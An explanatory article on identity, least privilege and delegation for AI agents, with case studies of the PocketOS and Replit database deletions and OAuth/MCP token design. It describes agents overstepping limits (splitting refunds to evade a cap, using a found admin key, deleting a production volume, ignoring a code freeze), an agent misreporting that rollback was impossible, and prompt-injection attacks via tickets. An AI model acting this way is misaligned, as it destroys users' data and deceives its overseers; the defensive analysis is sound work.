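# Securing AI agents that act across software systems: identity, least privilege and recovery

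## How AI agents get access to software systems

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software to reach a goal. Companies now connect agents to customer databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and payment systems, where an agent can change records as well as read them. Each of these systems needs to identify the program calling it and determine what that program may do. Identity and access management, the field that deals with this, developed around employees who log in and programs whose behaviour a developer fixed beforehand, and an agent fits neither description well. Organisations must also record what their agents did and repair any damage, and both tasks depend heavily on how the agent got its access.

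### One refund, call by call

A support agent might work for an employee named Alice, reading customer tickets, looking up invoices and issuing refunds in a billing system. A customer writes that the company charged him $40 twice for March, and Alice tells the agent to settle the ticket. Alice is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for.

The model outputs only text, so it cannot act on the billing system directly. To use an outside system, it writes a structured request, called a *tool call*, that gives the name of an operation and the values to use. Ordinary code around the model then sends the request on. Handling this ticket might take three tool calls: fetch the ticket, list the customer's March invoices, and refund the second charge.

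Each call includes a *credential*, data that proves an identity or grants access, such as a password, key or token. The billing system uses it for *authentication*, which establishes who is making the request, and *authorization*, which determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined both terms in 1975.

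The payments company Stripe runs such a system, with *API keys* as credentials. These are strings of characters that a program sends with every request. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that one program offers to others. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, anyone who holds an account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. A restricted key is instead set to None (the default), Read or Write for each kind of resource. If Alice's agent holds a key that can read invoices and write refunds, it can look up an invoice and issue a refund, but an attempt to trigger a payout returns an error. The operations and resources that a token permits are usually called its *scope*.

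Like a *bearer token*, an API key works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, warns that neither proves identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A billing system can therefore identify the key it receives, but has to assume who sent it. Stripe's *API keys* recommends policies that tie a key to known servers, for instance by network address, which makes that assumption somewhat safer.

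Even a genuine credential used by its rightful holder can permit too much. Alice authorized one refund of $40, but the key permits refunds in general. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes the same problem in email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, the system turns that into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service correctly validates the credential but has no rule about content or recipient. The survey's condition for avoiding this is that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy allows. For the refund, something has to compare the invoice and the amount with what Alice approved. That could be the billing system or a *policy check*, a decision by ordinary code outside the model on whether a tool call may proceed.

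### Whose identity the agent uses

Companies usually connect an agent in one of three ways, and the choice determines how much the billing system has to go on.

| Arrangement | Information that reaches the billing system | Calls the billing system can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows Alice's login | Alice's name, whether she or the agent acted | Only those it would refuse from Alice |
| The agent uses a shared service account | The account's name, with no sign of which agent called or who asked | Those outside the account's permissions, whoever asked |
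| The agent has its own identity and acts for Alice | The agent's name and, if the credential carries it, Alice's | Those that either the agent or Alice may not make |

Borrowing a login is the quickest of these to set up, and NIST describes it as a common pattern. An agent that runs on Alice's laptop under her user account has the same effect, even if she never shares her password. This weakens accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, Nagabhushanaradhya, Dissanayaka and colleagues, 2025), notes that logs often show an agent's call exactly as they would show the user's own. If a wrong refund appears under Alice's name, she cannot prove from the log that she did not issue it. The agent can also reach whatever else she can, which may have nothing to do with tickets.

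A *service account* belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers habitually create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent that uses a service account can also let people do things they aren't authorized to do themselves. Suppose Bob, a trainee with no right to issue refunds, tells the agent to issue one. The billing system receives a call from an account that may issue refunds, so it pays. Saltzer and Schroeder described the entity that holds permissions as the "unit of accountability", and here that unit includes every agent and employee behind the account. Cancelling the shared credential to stop one faulty agent also stops the others.

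So the recent literature leans towards giving agents a separate identity. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires that agents impersonate neither users nor deterministic services. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a practical rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting the whole ticket queue, should run under its own identity alone. It may read every ticket but change only a ticket's labels and where the ticket goes next. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity as well, so that the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Alice's refund is a task for one person, so under this rule Bob's request fails because he lacks the right.

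*Delegation* means granting an agent part of a principal's authority while keeping the two identities distinct. Existing tools do not provide this automatically. OAuth is the common standard for letting one application access another without sharing the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that companies that apply it to agents unmodified end up either replaying the user's token or issuing broad static API keys. Newer token formats can name both the principal and the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes identities that last for a single task or session, so an agent's permission to issue refunds could end when the support ticket closes.

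### Least privilege for a program that picks its own steps

Once an agent has its own identity, someone must decide how much access to give it. The standard approach is *least privilege*, which gives an identity only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. They also wanted systems to start from no access and add permissions, which is how Stripe's None setting works.

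A developer can work out which permissions a fixed script needs. Stripe advises customers to search their code for calls to its service and grant the permission each one needs, or to run the program in a test environment, read the request log and remove any permissions it never used. Both methods work only if the program keeps making the same kinds of calls. A nightly script that lists overdue invoices will do so, but an agent's calls depend on what it reads. It may need only two invoices for one ticket, then contracts and a year of payments for another about a wrong tax rate.

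Zhou and Zhang argue that agents differ from conventional systems in their control flow. In conventional systems, code fixes which component calls which, whereas an agent chooses its sequence of calls at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found along the way. South and colleagues observe that the instructions are also vaguer. A click on a "Refund" button clearly records what the user wants, but "Settle this ticket" contains no amount and might mean a refund, a credit on the next invoice or just an explanation.

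The access a task needs depends on the plan the agent picks. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and G for the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan that achieves the goal well enough and needs no permissions beyond the grant, so that A(π) ⊆ G. This is stricter than limiting permissions to what the chosen plan needs. Suppose the agent proposes to find double charges by sending the whole customer database to an outside analysis service. The plan may need every permission it uses, even though the agent could have settled the ticket by reading two invoices.

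When no adequate plan fits, someone has to decide whether to extend the agent's access. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for exploration, then requiring a separate request for anything more. Too many requests, however, can train people to click "allow" out of habit. NIST compares this risk to attacks in which a criminal floods a user with login prompts until the user approves one. Stripe reserves human review for sensitive actions. If a customer tags a restricted key as belonging to an agent, default rules send payouts, refunds and account changes to a designated reviewer. This default is sensible for most agents, but an agent that issues refunds all day could still overwhelm its reviewer with requests.

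### The confused deputy

Some misuse requires only the privileges that a task needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, a "nearly true story" from the computer timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, SYSX, so that it could save these statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The company kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. When a user supplied that name, the operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

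The compiler needed its licence, and nobody had faked an identity. Hardy concluded that the compiler carried authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that both designates a file and permits its use. To get debugging output, a user would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

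The support agent is in the same position as the compiler because it can issue refunds, the customer cannot, and it reads what the customer writes. *Prompt injection* is text that makes an agent that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. The Record gives the example of a CV with a hidden line that tells a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. A support ticket could similarly contain a line that tells the agent to refund every invoice on the account.

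Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this worse than the ordinary confused deputy. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because such models do not distinguish instructions from data. Tymshare's programmers could find the line of code that wrote the statistics and the line that wrote the user's output, and give each a different authority, but a model has no such lines. In remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC recommends reducing the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

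Hardy's idea still works outside the model. If ordinary code gives the agent a credential that covers only this customer's March invoices, an injected instruction can do little with it. Some companies instead hide credentials from the agent behind a proxy, a program that attaches the right key to each outgoing request. The agent then cannot leak the key, but Thakker warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is another confused deputy.

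### Mistake, hijacking and overreach

Suppose Alice's manager finds that the agent refunded far more than $40. Why it happened matters, because defences that work well against one cause can be useless against another.

The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as reading $40.00 as $4,000. Limits on access help most in this case. If each refund is limited to $100, the billing system refuses the call. But if a $40 refund call times out and the agent sends it again, the customer may receive $40 twice, since each refund is within the limit. Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier for every attempt so that the service can recognise a repeat, but they add that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the request, which makes the identifier ineffective. Afterwards, the manager can find this refund and any others like it if the agent has a separate identity and there is an *audit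 record*, a stored entry of which agent did what, for whom, when and under which permission. Recovery is also fairly easy, because the company can charge the customer again. This is a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier action that cannot be erased.

In a hijacking, text that an outsider put in the ticket causes the refund. Identity checks do not prevent this, since the call comes from the right agent, with a valid credential, in Alice's name. Limits cap the loss. The audit record shows the refund but may not show the reason, which is in the ticket, so an investigator needs both. Thakker proposes that companies rehearse a slower attack, in which a support agent processes a poisoned ticket and then spends a week adding small batches of other customers' records to its replies to the attacker. Each read and reply looks like normal work. Recovery helps least here, because the company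 cannot recall records that have reached the attacker. The attacker may also have had the agent save the instruction in its memory or a reply template, in which case the next session restarts the theft even after the company has revoked the old credentials.

In overreach, the agent pursues the goal Alice gave it by means she did not authorize, with no outsider involved. Suppose the company owes a customer $400, but the agent's refund limit is $100. The agent splits the sum into four refunds, or it searches the file system, finds an administrator's key and uses that. People call such conduct deliberate because the agent works around a refusal, but the label need not imply anything about the model's inner life. NIST warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths", and that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find orphaned credentials,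 which still work although nobody manages them. The warning is general, and NIST's post describes no particular case.

Limiting what the agent can do under its own identity only partly protects against overreach. The refund ceiling has to apply to the running total as well as to each refund, and the company has to remove or restrict every other credential the agent can reach. If the agent uses the administrator's key, the billing system records the administrator as the caller, so those actions can't be traced through the agent's own identity. The audit record can be more useful before the harm than after it, because a refused refund followed by a search through configuration files can warn of misuse. This works only if the systems log refusals and file reads and somebody is watching the logs. After such misuse, recovery has to start with finding out which systems the agent touched, since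 the log for its own identity no longer lists them all.

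## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and neither PocketOS nor Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, has suggested that an outsider was involved. The agent overreached, using a credential it found on a developer's machine. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. Railway gave its version within days in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the deletion but differ on what access Railway's tokens gave and what happened to the backups.

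### What the agent did

Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool in which a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, edits code and runs commands. The agent had a routine job in *staging*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Developers call the system that customers use *production*.

According to Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch in staging and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program. The agent sent the token in a single web request with the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. The database's backups disappeared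 from Crane's view at the same time. He says the whole sequence took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab reproduces the same request. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had asked for the deletion and that the API ran it immediately. The credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure come only from Crane's account.

It is less clear why the agent chose that volume. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Futurism considers Crane's account less reliable because it relies on the agent's explanation. The agent may have guessed wrong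 about staging, but other explanations would also fit the known facts.

### The controls that were missing

Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete volumes, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. The second claim is too strong, because a version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident described project tokens, which work in only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab says Crane's token had account scope, the widest Railway offers, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

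Crane is right on the narrower point that Railway limited its API tokens by where they worked, not by what they could do, so he could not have made one that only changed domains. Railway's sign-in guide for agents still sorted tokens by account, workspace and project in August 2026. A domains-only token would have been enough to prevent the deletion. So would a project token for staging, although Crane could not have managed his live domains with it. It is unclear whether a project token for production would have prevented it. About two years earlier, a customer called pascal reported on Railway's forum that the API refused some queries from a project token, even about a service in that token's own project. The API might also have refused `volumeDelete`, but neither account settles this.

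Keeping the token off the developer's machine would also have stopped this particular request, but it is a less dependable control because the agent was searching for any credential that worked. Railway's command-line program, which Railway recommends to coding agents, saves a login session on the user's machine. If Crane was logged in, the agent might have used that session instead of the missing token. Moving the token would have prevented the loss only if nothing else the agent could reach was able to delete a production volume.

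PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, which Abdelwahab describes as a way to keep an action in one from affecting the other. But an account-wide token works in both, so the separation did not constrain a program that held such a token. To separate the environments effectively, the company would have had to run staging work under an identity with no rights in production, on a machine with no production credentials. That alone would have been enough, whether or not the agent mistook one environment for the other, because the API would have refused the call.

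Crane's first demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Several programmers on the forum Hacker News pointed out that an agent able to write the deletion request could also write the confirmation, so typing a name would not stop it. One described a better version from his own work, in which the first request deletes nothing and returns a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code. Only a second request with that code carries out the deletion. The list might show the agent that the volume belonged to production, which could prevent an accidental deletion, but this design would not stop an agent that went ahead anyway.

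Requiring a person to approve the deletion through a separate channel would have prevented it, provided that the agent could not read the mailbox or phone used for approval. Crane argued in the thread that every destructive action should require this. Another commenter replied that deletions could then not be automated, which is a fair objection for companies that create and discard test volumes all day. The requirement makes more sense if it applies only to production. A policy check could enforce it, but the check would have to run at Railway's API, because the agent sent its request straight there and would have bypassed a check in another tool.

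### Where the backups were

Crane's angriest complaint is that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so one call removed both. Railway's *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Before April, tlonny had written on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, that he often wiped test volumes and dreaded wiping a production volume by mistake and losing its backups too. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes volume backups stored in a separate vault, from which a customer can restore after losing the volume.

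An independent backup would have limited the data loss to changes made since the last copy, though it would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now recommends a scheduled job that exports the database, for instance every night, and uploads the file to separate storage. PocketOS's copy was three months old on 24 April; with a nightly export, it would have lost at most a day of bookings. The guide also advises customers to practise restoring and to record how long it took and how old the copy was.

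Where a copy should be kept depends on what might destroy the original. Railway's guide allows the export to go to a storage bucket on Railway. That protects it from the loss of the volume, but an account token gives access to every resource in the account, presumably including the bucket. To be safe from an agent holding such a token, the copy has to be in another account whose password isn't stored on the same laptop.

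Keeping a backup with another company also protects against failures by the provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. The fund had copies in several Google regions, which did not prevent the deletion, but a backup with a third party saved the data. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took the company offline. Neither incident involved an AI agent.

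### Getting the data back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old, so PocketOS restored that one. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything from its infrastructure.

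Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, both report that figure as a 30-hour outage. Crane's post does not support this. By the time he wrote it, his customers were operating again on the old backup, with large gaps. The complete outage was therefore shorter than 30 hours, though the three months of missing data stayed missing for longer.

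Railway recovered the data on or shortly before Monday 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated that day, saying Cooper had told him Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab goes further and says that the customer has "all their data". The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, but Crane's relieved message gives no reason to doubt it.

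The recovery also casts doubt on the first reports that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who have not set up backups, in case of fire or hardware failure. He says the API call set off a chain of deletions that made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He does not specify which copy Railway used, so it is unclear whether the backups Crane was paying for were destroyed, as he thought, or only hidden. Either way, Crane could not restore recent data himself and had no way of knowing that anyone else could.

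Restoring an old copy of the database created a new problem because other systems also held records. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from PocketOS's database but still in Stripe, which went on billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Alice's refund could have the same problem. If her company restores its ticket database to the day before the agent paid the $40, the ticket will be open again even though the money has gone out. An agent that picks up the ticket may pay a second time unless it checks the billing system first.

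### Delayed deletion

Railway's main repair was to extend *delayed deletion*, a feature it already had. Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, takes an item out of use at once but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can restore it. In March 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced such a waiting period for whole projects. That August, *Changelog #0252* (2025) introduced a 48-hour grace period for volumes, with the comment that final deletion was "not how it should be". But the grace period applied only to volumes that people deleted through the dashboard. Calling `volumeDelete` through the API, which scripts and agents used, still erased the data immediately.

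Railway closed that gap on 1 May, a week after the incident, by giving the API the same 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway also now delays the deletion of the backups. None of this would have stopped the agent's request, and PocketOS would probably still have gone down until someone restored the volume. But Crane noticed within minutes, so an undo button alone could have had him back the same afternoon with all his data, instead of after several days. This control also works without checking whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent.

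Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" needs some qualification. In *Production Data Loss*, a customer (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reported on 7 May 2026 that they had accidentally replaced a production database volume. Support replied that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume, which empties it without deleting it. Another customer, ebuka101, had learned in 2025 that deleting an entire environment was also final. An agent that empties a disk or overwrites every row in a table does as much damage as one that deletes the disk. For overwritten rows, Railway offers continuous archiving, which lets a customer restore a Postgres database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks, provided the customer had already switched it on.

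Waiting periods work well for data that the provider keeps. A company could delay Alice's refunds by an hour, but once it has sent a payment, it cannot undo it the way a provider can restore deleted data.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A similar deletion preceded the one at PocketOS. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service that uses an agent to write applications and also hosts them. About nine days in, the agent deleted his application's production database, which held records on some 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin, who posted about the episode on X as it unfolded, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation and Replit's software did not enforce it, so the agent could still run the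 command that emptied the database.

The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier saved state was impossible, but he tried it himself and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand, as Crane did at PocketOS on the Saturday. In both cases the first information about recovery was wrong, although at Replit it came from the agent and at Railway from a dashboard that no longer showed the backups. A company that has practised restoring its data is less likely to be misled by either kind of error.

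Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit began giving each application separate databases for development and production. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not act, so that the software would enforce a code freeze. He said Replit already had a one-click restore.

The first of these Replit changes would not have saved PocketOS without narrower tokens as well. PocketOS had two environments, and its agent crossed between them with a credential that worked in both. Lemkin's agent needed no stolen key, because development and production shared one database, which the agent could access as part of its normal work. Railway's remedy would have done little for Lemkin, because his agent deleted the contents of a database and left its disk in place.

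### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length and barely blames himself. Many of the programmers on Hacker News noticed this and put the fault entirely on him. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss in part to a decision to give an agent access to production code, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a decision. The access came from a powerful token left in a forgotten place. That kind of carelessness is more ordinary and harder to guard against, because Crane did not know he was taking the risk. His position on backups is harder to defend. Railway's documentation included the warning about wiped volumes, which he quotes himself, and keeping a copy elsewhere was the one protection that depended only on him.

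In Railway's defence, Abdelwahab argues that its API worked as it always had. When an authenticated caller requests an operation, the API runs it, and the scripts that deploy customers' software rely on this. That explains why the API had no confirmation step, but not why it erased the data immediately, because a script that deletes a volume gets the same response whether the data is erased now or in two days. Railway had recognised the danger eight months earlier and fixed it for deletions made through its user interface. Leaving the API out of that fix was probably the mistake that did most to turn a bad request into a crisis, and Railway needed only a week to correct it.

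Abdelwahab wants agents to use Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents connect to outside tools and data. Crane warns against that server, saying that it has the same authorization model as the token the agent used. That contradicts Abdelwahab's description, in which users sign in through a browser, choose which projects to share and leave no token on disk. Abdelwahab also claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent found a token and wrote its own request instead of using tools chosen by Railway, and it could have done the same with the MCP server installed.

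The case against Cursor is harder to judge because only Crane has given an account. He quotes Cursor's documentation, which says "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might destroy production systems, and he reports that a member of Cursor's team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in enforcing the tool's planning mode. Tom's Hardware, writing after the recovery, had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If he had, Cursor failed badly, but if he had let the agent run commands unattended, it is less surprising that an ordinary-looking web request went through.

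The model tried to fix a login problem by deleting something. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. But the rule the agent quoted back to him prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud disk is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, as the agent's own explanation did afterwards, but a company can't write down every variation in advance. One Hacker News commenter argued that any failure will happen eventually unless a strong engineering control prevents it. Another compared this to expecting the ceiling to fall in because molecules move at random. The second commenter has a point about the literal claim, and nobody in the dispute knows how often an agent like this one does such a thing. But even a very low rate is too high for a business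 that keeps its only recent copy of the data where a single request can delete it, and a tired employee with the same token could have made the same request.

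## Delegation tokens and the Model Context Protocol

The token that the PocketOS agent found worked throughout the company's Railway account for anyone who sent it. It did not identify the caller as an agent or specify the agent's task. Standards for much narrower tokens have existed for years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet protocols, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, and later standards allow its tokens to include the agent's name, the name of any agent it passes work to, and details of the task. MCP bases its access rules on OAuth but has adopted only some of these additions.

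### How Alice grants access

OAuth involves four parties. Alice is the *resource owner*, the person who can grant the access. The support agent's software is the *client*. The billing API is the *resource server*, which holds the invoices. An *authorization server*, often the company's login system, checks who Alice is and issues tokens. They exchange messages in this order:

1. The agent's software makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the secret. It opens Alice's browser at the authorization server with a request that contains the hash, the software's identifier and the access it wants.
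2. Alice logs in there and sees what the agent is asking for. Her password goes only to the authorization server.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code.
4. The software sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from the first step.
5. If they match, the server returns an *access token*. It may add a *refresh token*, which the software can later trade for new access tokens without asking Alice again.
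6. The software attaches the access token to each request it makes to the billing API.

The secret and its hash are part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a later addition to OAuth. Someone who intercepts the authorization code cannot redeem it without the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if an authorization server does not advertise it. Ordinary software can carry out all six steps, so the token need never appear in text that the model reads.

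### What the token contains

OAuth 2.0 does not fix the format of an access token. A common choice is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named statements called *claims*. At 10:00 the authorization server might issue one with these claims, with times simplified for reading:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud":   "billing-api",
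  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

Alice is the subject (`sub`), the agent is the actor (`act`) and the billing API is the audience (`aud`), the only service that should accept the token. The billing API first checks the signature, which shows that the company's login system issued the token and that nobody has altered it. It then checks the claims. At 10:02, a request to list invoices succeeds, but a refund fails because the scope covers only reading. Any request at 10:06 fails because the token has expired. The API can log both names, so a wrong action the agent takes under Alice's authority no longer looks like her own.

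The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. Some contributors had seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use, which made them permanent keys in practice. Expiry does less to limit the agent itself, which can read many invoices in five minutes. If the software also holds a refresh token, the company has to protect that token as a long-lived credential.

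### Passing work to a second agent

Suppose the support agent leaves the invoice search to a specialised invoice agent. If it hands over its own token, the billing API will log the invoice agent's calls as the support agent's. OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way to get a new token instead.

The support agent gives the invoice agent a token whose audience is the invoice agent, so the billing API would refuse it. The invoice agent sends this to the authorization server as the *subject token*, together with an *actor token* that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the billing API. If company policy allows the request, the server issues a token in which Alice is still the subject, with a nested actor claim:

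```
"act": { "sub": "invoice-agent", "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } }
```

The outer name identifies the agent making the call, and the inner name identifies the agent that gave it the work. An investigator who finds this in a log can trace the call through both agents back to Alice.

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a call considers only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, nested in the `act` claim, are there for information. If the company has just suspended the support agent, the standard gives the billing API no grounds to refuse a call because that agent appears further down the chain. The claim also doesn't make the new token narrower than the old one, since the authorization server's policy decides that. It doesn't limit the length of the chain or force agents to use the exchange. If the support agent forwards its token instead,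 the record omits that step but still looks complete.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares nine standards and token formats against eight requirements for governing agents. They judge that Token Exchange fully covers tracing authority back to a person, partly covers narrowing it, and does not cover revocation. They rate two other formats, macaroons and Biscuit, higher on narrowing. Anyone holding such a token can add a restriction, such as "only this customer's March invoices", but nobody can remove one. These tokens are close to Hardy's capabilities. The support agent could narrow its token without contacting a server, but the billing API would have to support the format, and business software is more often built for OAuth.

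Companies that stay with OAuth have to set the missing limits through policy. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends narrowing scope at each hop and requires that scope never exceed the delegating principal's permissions. It also recommends a maximum chain length, which the authorization server can enforce by refusing further token exchanges.

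### The intersection rule

An agent's effective authority on any call should be the overlap of three sets:

**what Alice may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs**

The symbol ∩ means an action has to belong to every set. The first two sets follow from the Coalition for Secure AI's requirement that an agent have baseline permissions separate from those it exercises for someone else. The third applies least privilege to a single task.

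Suppose Alice can issue refunds of up to $500, and the support agent can read invoices and issue refunds of up to $100. The ticket about the double charge requires reading one customer's March invoices and issuing one refund of $40.

| Request | Person asking | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent reads the customer's March invoices | May | May | Needs it | Allowed |
| Alice's agent refunds the second charge of $40 | May | May | Needs it | Allowed |
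| Alice's agent refunds the customer $90 | May | May | Does not need it | Refused |
| Alice's agent refunds the customer $400 | May | May not | Does not need it | Refused |
| Bob asks the agent for the $40 refund | May not | May | Needs it | Refused |

An ordinary token with the scope `refunds:write` would fail to block the $90 refund, because both Alice and the agent may issue refunds of that size. However, the rule does not stop the agent from sending the valid $40 request twice, since each copy lies inside all three sets.

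The sets can also change after the authorization server has compared them. If Alice loses her refund rights at 10:01, a token issued at 10:00 is out of date. The Coalition therefore wants each service in a chain to check authority again, including the last one, where the action takes effect. For the invoice agent, the company adds two more sets, one for what that agent may do and one for what its part of the job needs. Adding a set can only remove permissions, so the invoice agent can read a few invoices but cannot issue refunds.

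The rule is applied to each call separately, which leaves two weaknesses. A hijacked agent can still misuse the permissions inside the overlap, which systems such as Progent are meant to address by checking the content of each action. Two agents could also do together what neither could do alone. For example, if the invoice agent may read customer records and a mail agent may write to outsiders, the two can send records out of the company without either exceeding its permissions.

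The task's permissions are the hardest to specify, because nobody knows in advance what a ticket will require. MCP lets an agent start with limited access and request more.

### The MCP rules of 28 July 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download the protocol's software development kits more than 400 million times a month. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data, and the *MCP client* is the agent's side of the connection. Under the access rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server is an OAuth resource server and the MCP client is an OAuth client.

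The support agent first calls the billing company's MCP server without a token. The server returns an error that points to its authorization server and, ideally, lists the scopes the request needs. Alice then approves access in her browser as described above. The client must name the intended MCP server in both the browser request and the token request, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for another service. A token for the ticket server therefore fails at the billing server, even if both servers use the same login system. Not every authorization server supports naming the intended server, but clients must include the name anyway.

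When the agent later tries to issue a refund, the server should reply with a second kind of error that lists the missing scope. The client then asks Alice for a token that includes it. This *step-up* procedure suits a program whose needs emerge as it works, but each new request also includes every scope the client asked for before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The token therefore tends to grow over a long session, and by the fifth ticket it may still permit whatever the first four required. A company that wants to limit the agent to the task's set of scopes has to start each ticket with a fresh, narrow token.

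#### The ban on token passthrough

Many MCP servers hold no data and pass requests to another service. For example, Alice's company might run an MCP server in front of its payment provider's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to that API, although that would be the easiest design. The server has to obtain a separate token from the payment provider's authorization server.

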